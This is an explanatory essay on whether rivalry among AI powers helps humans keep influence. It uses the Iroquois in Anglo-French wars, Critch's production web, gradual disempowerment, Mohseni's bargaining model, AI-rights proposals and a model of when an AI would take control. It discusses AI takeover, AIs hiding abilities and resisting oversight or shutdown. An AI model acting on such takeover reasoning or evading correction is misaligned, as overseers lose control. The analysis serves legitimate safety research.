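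*Haudenosaunee Communities and Imperial Warfare, 1744–1763* (Hopkins, 2025) describes what the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, gained from the rivalry between Britain and France. The Mohawks, who lived nearest the fighting, agreed in 1746 to scout and fight for the British in return for pay. One war leader, Gingegoe, collected £500 within two months in 1747, while New York set aside only £170 for presents to all six Iroquois nations in 1755. When Britain and France went to war again in the mid-1750s, two British commanders competed for the same Iroquois fighters. William Shirley promised up to ten shillings a day, which annoyed William Johnson, who ran Britain's relations with the northern nations and wanted to pay two.

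The Senecas, far to the west and near the French at Fort Niagara, did well without fighting for Britain. French gifts to them were so generous that one of Johnson's agents wrote that he was ashamed of his own. In 1756 Johnson built a fort for an eastern Seneca town and sent corn when food was short. The following year the Senecas, who had about 1,000 fighting men and had sent him none, asked for a blacksmith and a trader. Johnson doubted their loyalty, but the British commander-in-chief feared losing them and told him to agree at once. Between March 1755 and October 1756 Johnson spent nearly £20,000 on Iroquois support, yet only two Onondaga men helped defend Fort Oswego when the French captured it.

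The rivalry also harmed the people who benefited from it. Several leading Mohawks died in the battle of Lake George in 1755, soldiers trampled crops, and the wars kept men from hunting. Johnson's terms became harsher too. In June 1758 he told Cayuga visitors that his smiths were too busy with the weapons of Britain's warriors to mend theirs. In December, after frost had ruined the crops of the Oneidas and Tuscaroras, he said he would have been more willing to help if their men had been fighting for him.

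The Iroquois eventually sided with the British, who conquered Canada in 1760, and France gave up its claims there in 1763. With the French gone, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back on presents and restricted sales of gunpowder. In 1763 several western nations and some Senecas went to war with the British in what became known as Pontiac's War. That year the British government issued a proclamation that tried to protect Native lands but, according to an EBSCO reference article, did not provide true sovereignty. The Iroquois still had some standing because the British used them as intermediaries with the western nations, but they could no longer turn to the French when British terms were bad.

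### Two conditions for using a rivalry

The case suggests that a weaker party with something to offer can benefit from a rivalry for as long as the rivalry lasts. The Senecas had bargaining power because they might join the French, and they lost it when the French withdrew. The wages, corn and blacksmiths that the Iroquois had won gave them no lasting leverage over Britain. Humans in a similar position would do better to ask for things that keep their value after the rivalry ends, such as the locally run defences that Buterin recommends.

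The Iroquois did not regain what they had lost when Britain and its colonists went to war in 1775, though both sides wanted their warriors. The Six Nations of the Iroquois first called the war a "family affair" and declared themselves neutral. But the pressures of war broke the confederacy, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. Four of the nations sided with the British while many Oneidas and Tuscaroras supported the Americans, and the Iroquois fought each other. The peace treaty of 1783 did not mention them. They had rival powers to bargain with and warriors to offer, but they no longer acted together.

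What the Iroquois could offer also varied by place and over time. In the war of the 1740s, Johnson gave Mohawk families food and clothing as well as paying the men. He gave nothing similar to the families of western Iroquois fighters, who, Hopkins explains, had less leverage because they lived far from the fighting. The western nations had already lost another advantage. Fur traders from the Great Lakes used to cross Iroquois country on the way to Albany, giving presents in return for shelter and safe passage. Then the British built a post at Oswego and the French built one at Niagara, each hoping to win the trade. The traders no longer had to make the journey, so the competition that earned the Iroquois wages at the new posts also ended the presents.

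## The case that competition itself closes the way back

Competition between Britain and France for the fur trade ended the traders' presents to the Iroquois, though neither country intended this. Some writers on AI fear that competition among several AI powers could similarly shut out humanity as a whole, without any of the powers intending it. They worry that there would then be no ruler to overthrow.

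### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes this case through a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first, competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions based on a firm's cash flow, work and messages. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that automate their decisions work faster and win more deals, so firms in nearly every industry adopt the software to keep up. Some even replace their chief executives with it.

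Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities then begin to trade with each other, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from any firm outside it. One firm in the web develops an engineering version of the software, which improves the management version. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

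After humans lose their jobs, they also lose the ability to oversee the firms. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms in the web, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Competition law does not help because it is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting excellent goods at very low prices. Even board members cannot tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals threaten human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines do not.

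Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules attract more of the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government does, because it would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In this version, people have survived, understand the problem and still have governments, but they have no realistic way to recover.

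### Why replacing one actor changes nothing

Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", which means that it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front may change several times, but the group still arrives.

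In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Suppose a firm with 10% of a market keeps its human managers and grows by 2% a year, while its automated rivals grow by 10%. After 20 years its share will have fallen to about 2.4%. If its board gives in and automates, the firm joins the web. If a government instead closes the most ruthless firm, that firm's customers move to the next one.

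War can work in the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack. In one version a machine retaliates automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate under standing orders. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Giving the decision back to people does not help if they must follow the same policy.

Competition between powers weakens one of the main arguments for having many of them. Invasion, emigration and the example of other countries can all replace a bad ruler with a better one, but the new government or company would face the same rivals as the old one and so have the same reasons to automate.

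Critch still thinks the problem is tractable. Persuading a whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one walker to stay behind, and firms and countries might likewise reduce competitive pressure for everyone at once. He wants both this collective effort and AI systems that strongly prefer not to push humans aside. His stories are fiction, so they illustrate how such a process could work without giving evidence of how likely it is.

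### Why institutions have served people

Critch's stories are mostly about firms. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to states and culture. They think all these systems have served people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems have needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. They think most people underestimate how much this need has mattered, since nobody has ever seen it disappear.

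In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere by default. Human abilities may even begin to decline before AI is ready, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that people would lose the skills they need to take back command.

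States have also depended on their citizens. Governments paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. These states need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison supports the argument only in part, because institutions built before the money arrives may survive it. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it still is one.

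Ideas have been able to spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, share and consume most of a culture, an ideology could keep spreading even if it were disastrous for humans. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

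People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, considers teams of humans and AIs whose output no longer reflects what the humans value. If these teams outcompete people who work without AI, a growing share of important work will reflect the wrong values, even though people take part in all of it.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

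People who lose influence over the economy might hope to use the state to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and the friendlier rules that result bring them more profit. Tobacco companies influenced policy and public opinion this way for decades.

Even a successful fix for one problem can create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty, but the government gains economic leverage over them and no longer relies on their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power would help only if AI had not already shaped their opinions.

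A single country also has trouble opting out. If some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in control, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. They think people can still intervene, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

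The loss might be hard to notice at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable or even grow richer while they make a shrinking share of decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems can pay more for them or use them more efficiently. People would have the least reason to reverse the process during the comfortable stage, which would be the best time to do it.

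Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, raises a similar worry under assumptions more favourable to humans. He assumes that many human institutions share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI has insatiable goals. Even then, he argues, separate harms could combine into a catastrophe much worse than their sum. For example, disinformation could paralyse a government just as it needed to respond to mass unemployment. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately sets aside AI's benefits.

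### Bostrom's argument for a coordinator

Bostrom (2004) had already asked what could stop such a process in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers. Some copies find it efficient to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Copies that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. Eventually the world may be rich and complex but contain nobody who is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because anyone who takes time for friendship, music or play falls behind.

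Bostrom sees two possible remedies. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from appearing, but he thinks some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure and copy themselves many times. Preventing new ruthless competitors might also require a static society that bans experiments. The second is to change which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing this kind of outsourcing and subsidising people who keep their full range of abilities.

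A single state could adopt such taxes, but it would become less productive than rivals that did not. In the long run it would have to drop the policy or become marginal, and its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy in advance. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading somewhere terrible, only a singleton can change its course, because a singleton has no outside competitors. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution is heading there or that it is not.

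If Bostrom is right, the way to escape harmful competition is to create the kind of order that could be hardest to undo if it went wrong. His broad definition of a singleton makes this problem a little less severe, since it includes a stable alliance of leading powers that enforces only a few basic rules.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. A world government could in principle prevent this, but so could strong coordination among countries or a strong advantage for defenders. A country that nobody can conquer does not need to be as productive as its neighbours. But its neighbours could still claim everything that nobody yet owns, including resources in space, and Bostrom would count this as a tremendous loss even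 if the country survived.

### Letting AIs compete while people decide

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the milder argument that competition interferes with deliberation, by which he means working out what we want, learning from each other and settling disagreements. Competition does this because it rewards people for adopting whatever beliefs and habits help them win.

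Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could agree to stop competing until they had settled their differences, but each would have to trust the other not to build up an advantage in the meantime. Christiano suggests that they instead hand the competition to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep Alice and Bob safe. The two can then take their time deciding what they want before telling their AIs how to use the winnings. Neither needs to submit to a world authority, and people can still change course later.

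This works only if the AIs are loyal. If the most competitive AI is one that wants power for itself, Alice's best move against Bob is to build an AI that will later compete with her. Christiano acknowledges that Alice and Bob will try to manipulate each other while they talk, and he doubts there is a clean solution. He also notes that they could agree more easily to treat each other well before either knew who was winning, but their AIs may settle the contest before they finish talking.

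Competition also has a benefit that Christiano is nervous about losing. At present, groups with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose influence to groups that see the world more accurately. In a discussion of the proposal, he and a commenter disagreed about whether competition removes only a few people who go wrong or keeps nearly everyone from going wrong, in which case separating it from deliberation would be a mistake. Christiano saw little evidence for the permanent backsliding that the commenter feared.

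### Why would loyal AIs let this happen?

Christiano's sharpest objection to Critch's story is that a firm whose AI served its shareholders could still automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible, then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. An AI chief executive that saw trouble coming would explain it to the board, and if oxygen ran short it would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as it had to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano asked which decision, by which firm, went against its owners. Another commenter thought the story simply described misaligned AI.

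Critch answered that an AI could obey its board at every step. At first the AI meets the board regularly to learn what it wants. The board then notices that these meetings slow the firm down and tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that it will make more choices the board would dislike, but the board tells it to continue. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

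He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. Even a very small error rate can matter over many choices. An AI that makes the right choice 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 choices in a row without a mistake, and almost no chance of making a million. However, this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and leaves out correction, and a firm can survive many small errors if somebody notices them.

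Christiano and Critch both thought that protecting human values would take very few resources in the long run, and that a disaster of this kind would result from a failure to bargain. Christiano thought the most likely damage would come from war or a scramble for resources in space, which treaties might prevent. Critch thought that firms with no concern for people could win quickly in the early years, before anyone had agreed on such a treaty.

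The better a firm's AI can predict its owners' wishes, the less the firm gains by leaving them out. An AI that knew what the board would decide would lose little by obeying it, and Christiano's objection would largely succeed. But a board that stopped meeting its AI could not check those predictions, so it could discover a gradual change in them only from the results.

### Has competition not served people well?

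Over the past two centuries, people in competing firms and countries have become healthier, freer and much richer. It is reasonable to expect this to continue unless something important changes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would change something important, because competition rewarded countries for looking after people they needed to work and fight. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

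Bostrom doubts that past progress is strong evidence that life's prospects are good. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and all of them would look back on a long history of success. We would therefore see a history like ours whether life's prospects were generally good or terrible. This argument is strongest for the long record of evolution. It does less to explain away the last two centuries, since people could have observed two centuries of decline. For that period, the argument that rulers and firms needed people is stronger.

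### Owners, leaders and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 post, is the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Some humans would still own companies and land after wages disappeared, and loyal AIs could invest for them. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and since only dozens of people would be involved, they should be able to coordinate. The post considers a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

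Kulveit replied that ownership depends on states to enforce it, and that formal power often outlives real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Kulveit also thinks that governments would align their AIs to institutions rather than to their nominal leaders. A reader objected that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and a later revolution overthrew James II. The example may therefore fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

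The critic also tried to make the strongest case for the other side, using a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. To stay competitive, people must use AIs that pass on a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to the AIs' own ends. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop selling AIs that tell the truth about it. The critic found this coherent but unlikely, because people would have strong reasons to want truthful AI.

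Even if the critic is right, recovery would not be easier for most people. A few dozen owners and officials would keep their power, and everyone else would have to win influence back from them. More hopefully, the critic argues that a gradual loss, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand it and respond. But this helps only if they respond before the process has weakened the institutions they would need. Kulveit and colleagues have not shown how quickly that would happen, and a commenter on their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, also asked for more concrete scenarios.

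In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that speeds up the loss but ignore feedback that could slow it, such as political movements, strikes and revolts, and that they assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička expects the future to branch, and some branches might reverse.

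Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the rural workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. Resistance in one country also leaves its competitors free to continue, as in Critch's story of the countries that had to relax their rules. Jedlička hopes today's threatened workers will do better, because many are highly skilled and able to organise. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, the studios still needed them to write scripts.

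## The case that human leverage matters more than the number of AI powers

Hollywood's writers could bargain over AI in 2023 because the studios still needed them. Mohseni thinks that how humans fare alongside advanced AI will depend much more on this kind of need than on the number of AI powers. Mohseni bases this argument on a model in which a human population bargains with an AI population.

Many people hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other and that both will gain from working together. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, has argued that people keep their bargaining power, at work and in politics, as long as they remain indispensable. Mohseni asks what people would get once AI no longer needed them.

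### The bargaining model

Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the other side appeared. Suppose a village has a river to itself until a powerful neighbour moves in upstream and will divert half the water unless they reach a deal. The village will accept a deal that leaves it 60%, although it used to have all the water. An agreement between humans and AI could likewise be peaceful and voluntary, and still leave people worse off than before AI existed.

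In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans receive the share *x*, and the AI keeps 1 − *x* to use for its own goals. The outcome depends mainly on five quantities:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. At 0 it depends on humans completely, and at 1 it does not need them.
- γ is the cost humans can impose: the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.
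- *x*ₕ is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- δ is the fraction of their pre-AI wellbeing that humans would lose if bargaining failed.
- *p* is the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, which covers advantages such as patience and speed.

Suppose humans receive a share *x* of resources. An AI with capability κ then produces κ(1 − *x*) if that share is enough to keep humans working, and κθ(1 − *x*) if it is not. Human wellbeing is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their wellbeing was about 0.63. If AI triples *s*, the share they need to reach that level, *x*ₕ, is one third.

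Mohseni uses a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash to work out the agreement. Each side's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus what it would get without one. The agreed share is the one that maximizes (human gain)^(1−*p*) × (AI gain)^*p*, where *p* is the AI's bargaining power, so a higher *p* gives the AI more of the benefit of cooperating.

### What an AI would pay for human help

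Suppose the AI does not care about humans and they cannot harm it. It can get κθ alone, where θ is its independence from humans, or κ(1 − *x*) with human help after giving humans the share *x*. It gains from cooperating only if *x* is below 1 − θ, while humans end up better off than before AI only if *x* is above *x*ₕ. Both can therefore benefit only if θ is below 1 − *x*ₕ. With *x*ₕ at one third, θ must be below two thirds. The share must also be large enough to keep humans working.

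Suppose an AI with a capability of 100 could produce half its output alone. If humans receive 40% of the resources, the AI produces 60 instead of 50, and human wellbeing rises from 0.63 to 0.70. Any human share between a third and a half would benefit both sides.

Now suppose the AI could produce 80% of its output without humans. It would then do better alone than by giving them more than 20% of the resources, and with 20% their wellbeing would be only 0.45. The limit would still be 20% for a more capable AI, since one with a capability of 1,000 would produce 800 alone.

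Humans may also do badly when a good agreement is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only enough to get them to accept or keep working. If failed talks would cost humans half their earlier wellbeing, the half-independent AI could get their help for about 13% of the resources, which would leave their wellbeing at 0.32. Mohseni also traces an illustrative path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. Humans fall below their pre-AI wellbeing when the AI's independence is about 0.34, long before it reaches two thirds.

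Threats can raise the most humans could get from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Suppose a fully independent AI can produce 100, and humans could destroy 40 of that in a conflict. The AI would concede as much as 40% of the resources to avoid the fight, which is more than the third that humans need. But if its output grew to 1,000 and humans could still destroy only 40, it would concede at most 4%. Such an AI would also do better without humans, so it would have a lasting reason to remove the threat.

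### Competition among AIs for human partners

The number of AI powers matters in the model when two or more AIs bid for human help and humans can work with only one of them. The winner is fully productive, and the losers must work without humans. Each AI raises its offer until winning is worth no more to it than losing. At that point humans receive 1 − θ, which is the full value of their help and no more. The table applies this result to the case where humans need a third of the resources.

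| AIs' independence (θ) | Largest share that rival AIs would offer | Human wellbeing with that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 144% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 123% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Humans might refuse the worst of these offers, but refusing would also leave them below their earlier wellbeing.

The number of AI powers can make a large difference while the AIs still depend on humans. At an independence of 0.5, a single AI with nearly all the bargaining power might leave humans with half their earlier wellbeing, whereas rival AIs would bid until humans were 23% better off than before. At 0.9, even a hundred rivals would offer humans only a tenth of the resources. The number also matters only if the AIs are real rivals, and Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain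 as a single party.

Mohseni concludes that competition sets the price of what humans supply but does not create demand for it. This is more convincing for trade than for war. As long as a contest between two AIs is close, even weak humans could decide it by joining one side, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's coalitions. Rivalry can therefore give humans leverage that Mohseni's model leaves out.

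### Which humans have the leverage

Humans may also have to compete with each other. Suppose an AI needs one input that several identical groups of people could supply. If one group asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can undercut it. The price falls until the supplier gains nothing from the deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Two countries that could both make the necessary chips might therefore get very little for them unless they agreed to sell jointly.

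A group with sole control of an input would do much better, but the benefit might not spread. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, this elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them at an independence of 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority would not need the AI's care at that level.

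### Deals made before the leverage is gone

A two-period version of the model shows how the commitment problem could stop AI development. After the first period, humans can either halt development and keep their existing agreement, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI.

In one example, humans receive all the resources in the first period and have a wellbeing of 0.95. In the second period, better technology would let them reach the same level with only 30% of the resources, so the AI could have the other 70% without making them worse off. But if the AI by then had nearly all the bargaining power and no need for humans, their wellbeing would drop to about 0.13. Humans who foresaw this would halt development, but a binding promise of at least 30% of the resources would let it continue.

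Such a promise would be hard to enforce because the AI might later outthink whoever was enforcing it. People would also have to secure it while they could still halt the AI, and Mohseni advises against halting an AI for its capability alone. If people stopped every AI that seemed too capable, even a well-intentioned one might have a reason to hide its abilities.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under present law, an AI is the property of its maker, which can delete it at will. If the AI's goals differ from its maker's, each has a reason to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking,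 whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

Courts could not enforce a promise not to attack, since a successful attacker could get rid of the courts. But they could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges both sides will have earned more than the 5,000 they could gain by attacking. A side that expects an attack should still strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs the rights early, while humans could still dominate them, because giving up that advantage would show that humans intended to trade.

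The plan works only if future trade is valuable enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that it would only increase the number of exchanges required. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange were worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series would total 300. The total could exceed 5,000 only if the decline were less than 0.06% per exchange. These figures are illustrative, and real gains might be much larger. But Mohseni expects the gains from trade to shrink towards zero as AI stops depending on humans, which would limit the total in the same way.

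Owning property might also help AIs become independent sooner. Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs that hold rights from investing in weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. Their model treats all AIs as one player, so it does not show whether rivalry among AIs would make the arrangement more stable.

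### Whether AI will stop needing humans

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. One objection comes from comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if you have a better use for your time. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour would do better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long, because doing it herself would cost her $500 of work. In the same way, an AI with too few chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people do not use up chips. But if the AI were short of energy, people would be competing with it for what it needed most, and it might do better to let them starve.

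Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human help is worth something to the AI, and that help has to be worth at least as much as the resources humans need. If human maintenance added 5% to an AI's output, the AI would give humans at most 5% of the resources, which would be far too little if they needed a third. If technology made resources in human hands 30 times as productive, humans would need only about 3%, and the arrangement could work. Growth therefore helps humans as long as their needs shrink faster than the value of their help. Mohseni doubts that needs can shrink indefinitely, because people will always require some land, food and energy.

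Nobody knows whether AI will ever be fully independent of humans. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. People may fare better, since new kinds of work could keep appearing for them, and Mohseni allows that AI might then always depend on humans.

### Whether humans can keep the power to impose costs

Even if AIs no longer needed humans, humans could try to make conflict harmful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. An imperfect off-switch might also be enough, since a substantial chance of being shut down would give AIs a reason to avoid conflict.

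Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how large a penalty would deter an AI from taking control. In the model, the AI earns a fixed reward at every step but risks being shut down by humans. It can end that risk by taking control, which carries a one-time penalty. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1% per step, and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the previous one. Cooperation is then worth about 50 rewards and a takeover is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the AI will take over if the penalty is less than about 49 rewards. If it instead valued each step's reward 10% less than the previous one, it would not take over even with no penalty.

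The cost required to deter the AI is a multiple of what the AI earns, so it rises with the AI's productivity. This supports Mohseni's view that a fixed threat would lose its force. But Saklakov assumes a single AI whose takeovers always succeed. If takeovers could fail, or if the AI had rivals ready to exploit a damaging fight, humans might be able to deter it with a smaller threat.

The threat of shutdown also gives an AI a reason to attack. In Saklakov's model, an AI that faced no risk of shutdown would expect 100 rewards from cooperation and at most 99 from a takeover.

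### Whether an independent AI would harm humans

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports legal rights for AIs and doubts that people would be in danger once AIs no longer needed them. Barnett argues that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less useful. Few people have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers today, because hunter-gatherers hardly ever get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to oppose them.

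Mohseni agrees that an AI might leave humans alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they had. This is much less likely if its goals are insatiable, meaning it could always use more land or energy. Such an AI would not have to start a war, because it could outbid people for what they needed. Saklakov's calculation does not settle this, since a takeover in that model brings safety but no extra resources. A commenter on Barnett's post also feared that AIs could jointly threaten humans into handing over their property. Barnett thought people would still end up better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more, and that they could have a comfortable retirement.

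An independent AI would also need to care more about humans if its goals were insatiable. Mohseni measures care as the weight an AI gives to human wellbeing compared with its own goals, from 0 to 1. If humans need a third of the resources and cannot penalize the AI, the weight must be above 0.84 for an AI with a capability of 10 and above 0.98 for one with a capability of 100. The exact thresholds depend on the units chosen, but in any units they approach 1 as capability grows. If the AI's goals were satiable, a moderate weight could be enough. Even then, care might not last, because AI variants that kept more for themselves could spread unless someone reliably punished them.

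Barnett's comfortable retirement is therefore most plausible if AI goals are satiable, but it might still leave people without influence. Mohseni shows that an AI must care about people to some degree to accept correction from them, even when its goals are modest. More effective oversight is a greater threat to those goals, so the AI must care about people more to accept it. An AI that cared too little to accept oversight could still let people live well, but it would not let them change the terms they live under.

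## Rivals directed by people and rivals that are misaligned AI systems

Barnett imagines people retiring comfortably among AI systems that no longer answer to them. Christiano's Alice and Bob still control the AIs that compete on their behalf. Both worlds have many AI powers, but someone who wanted to regain influence would go about it very differently in each. People who argue about whether rivalry helps humans are often thinking of different kinds of rivals.

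Amadori and colleagues describe a similar split among experts. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. They broadly agree with believers in the dominance doctrine about the speed and extent of AI progress, but the two groups disagree about whether the operators can stay in command. A third group, which holds the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning the existing economic and political order. Someone in this group who hears "many AI powers" will picture today's states and companies with better software, and will see recovery as ordinary politics.

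### Four cases

| | Who has lost influence | Who could regain it | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power, human-directed | Everyone outside the ruling group | Insiders who break ranks, or the population if the rulers still need it | Splits among the rulers, reform from above, voting rights built into the AI's goals at the start |
| One power, misaligned | Everyone, including the AI's makers | Possibly nobody | Leverage while the AI still needs people, or a breakdown or change of goals in the AI |
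| Many powers, human-directed | Most people to some degree, especially in weaker or more repressive states | Citizens, weaker states, officials who change sides | Elections, strikes, alliances, emigration, treaties |
| Many powers, misaligned | Everyone, including the AIs' makers | People who control something that one of the AIs needs | Selling help to one AI against another, or threatening damage |

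Bostrom lists things that limit the damage when one state goes wrong, such as emigration and the example of better societies. These mostly apply when people direct the many powers. The coalitions Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe are meant to apply to AIs with goals of their own. Evidence for one of these arguments is therefore weak evidence for the other.

### Many powers that take orders from people

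If people command the rival AIs, ordinary politics can still change what the AIs do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a means of control, because a government that acts against its voters' goals risks losing office. Rulers can also control voters, for example by restricting speech, and AI may help rulers more than voters. But dissidents in one country can look for support in another, and a general who changes sides can bring obedient drones along. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that advanced AI might help states monitor arms agreements and make promises they cannot break.

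The same paper mainly warns that a race between the United States and China would expose each country to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of its own AI. Misjudgement could lead to war. Planes and missiles are easy to count but AI strength is not, so both governments might expect to win. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled its weapons. Automation would leave leaders less time to notice such mistakes.

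Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war, since both have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The danger of war would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. If the United States won, its monopoly on superintelligence could help somebody become dictator there.

### Why rivals cut corners

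*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects safety when *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

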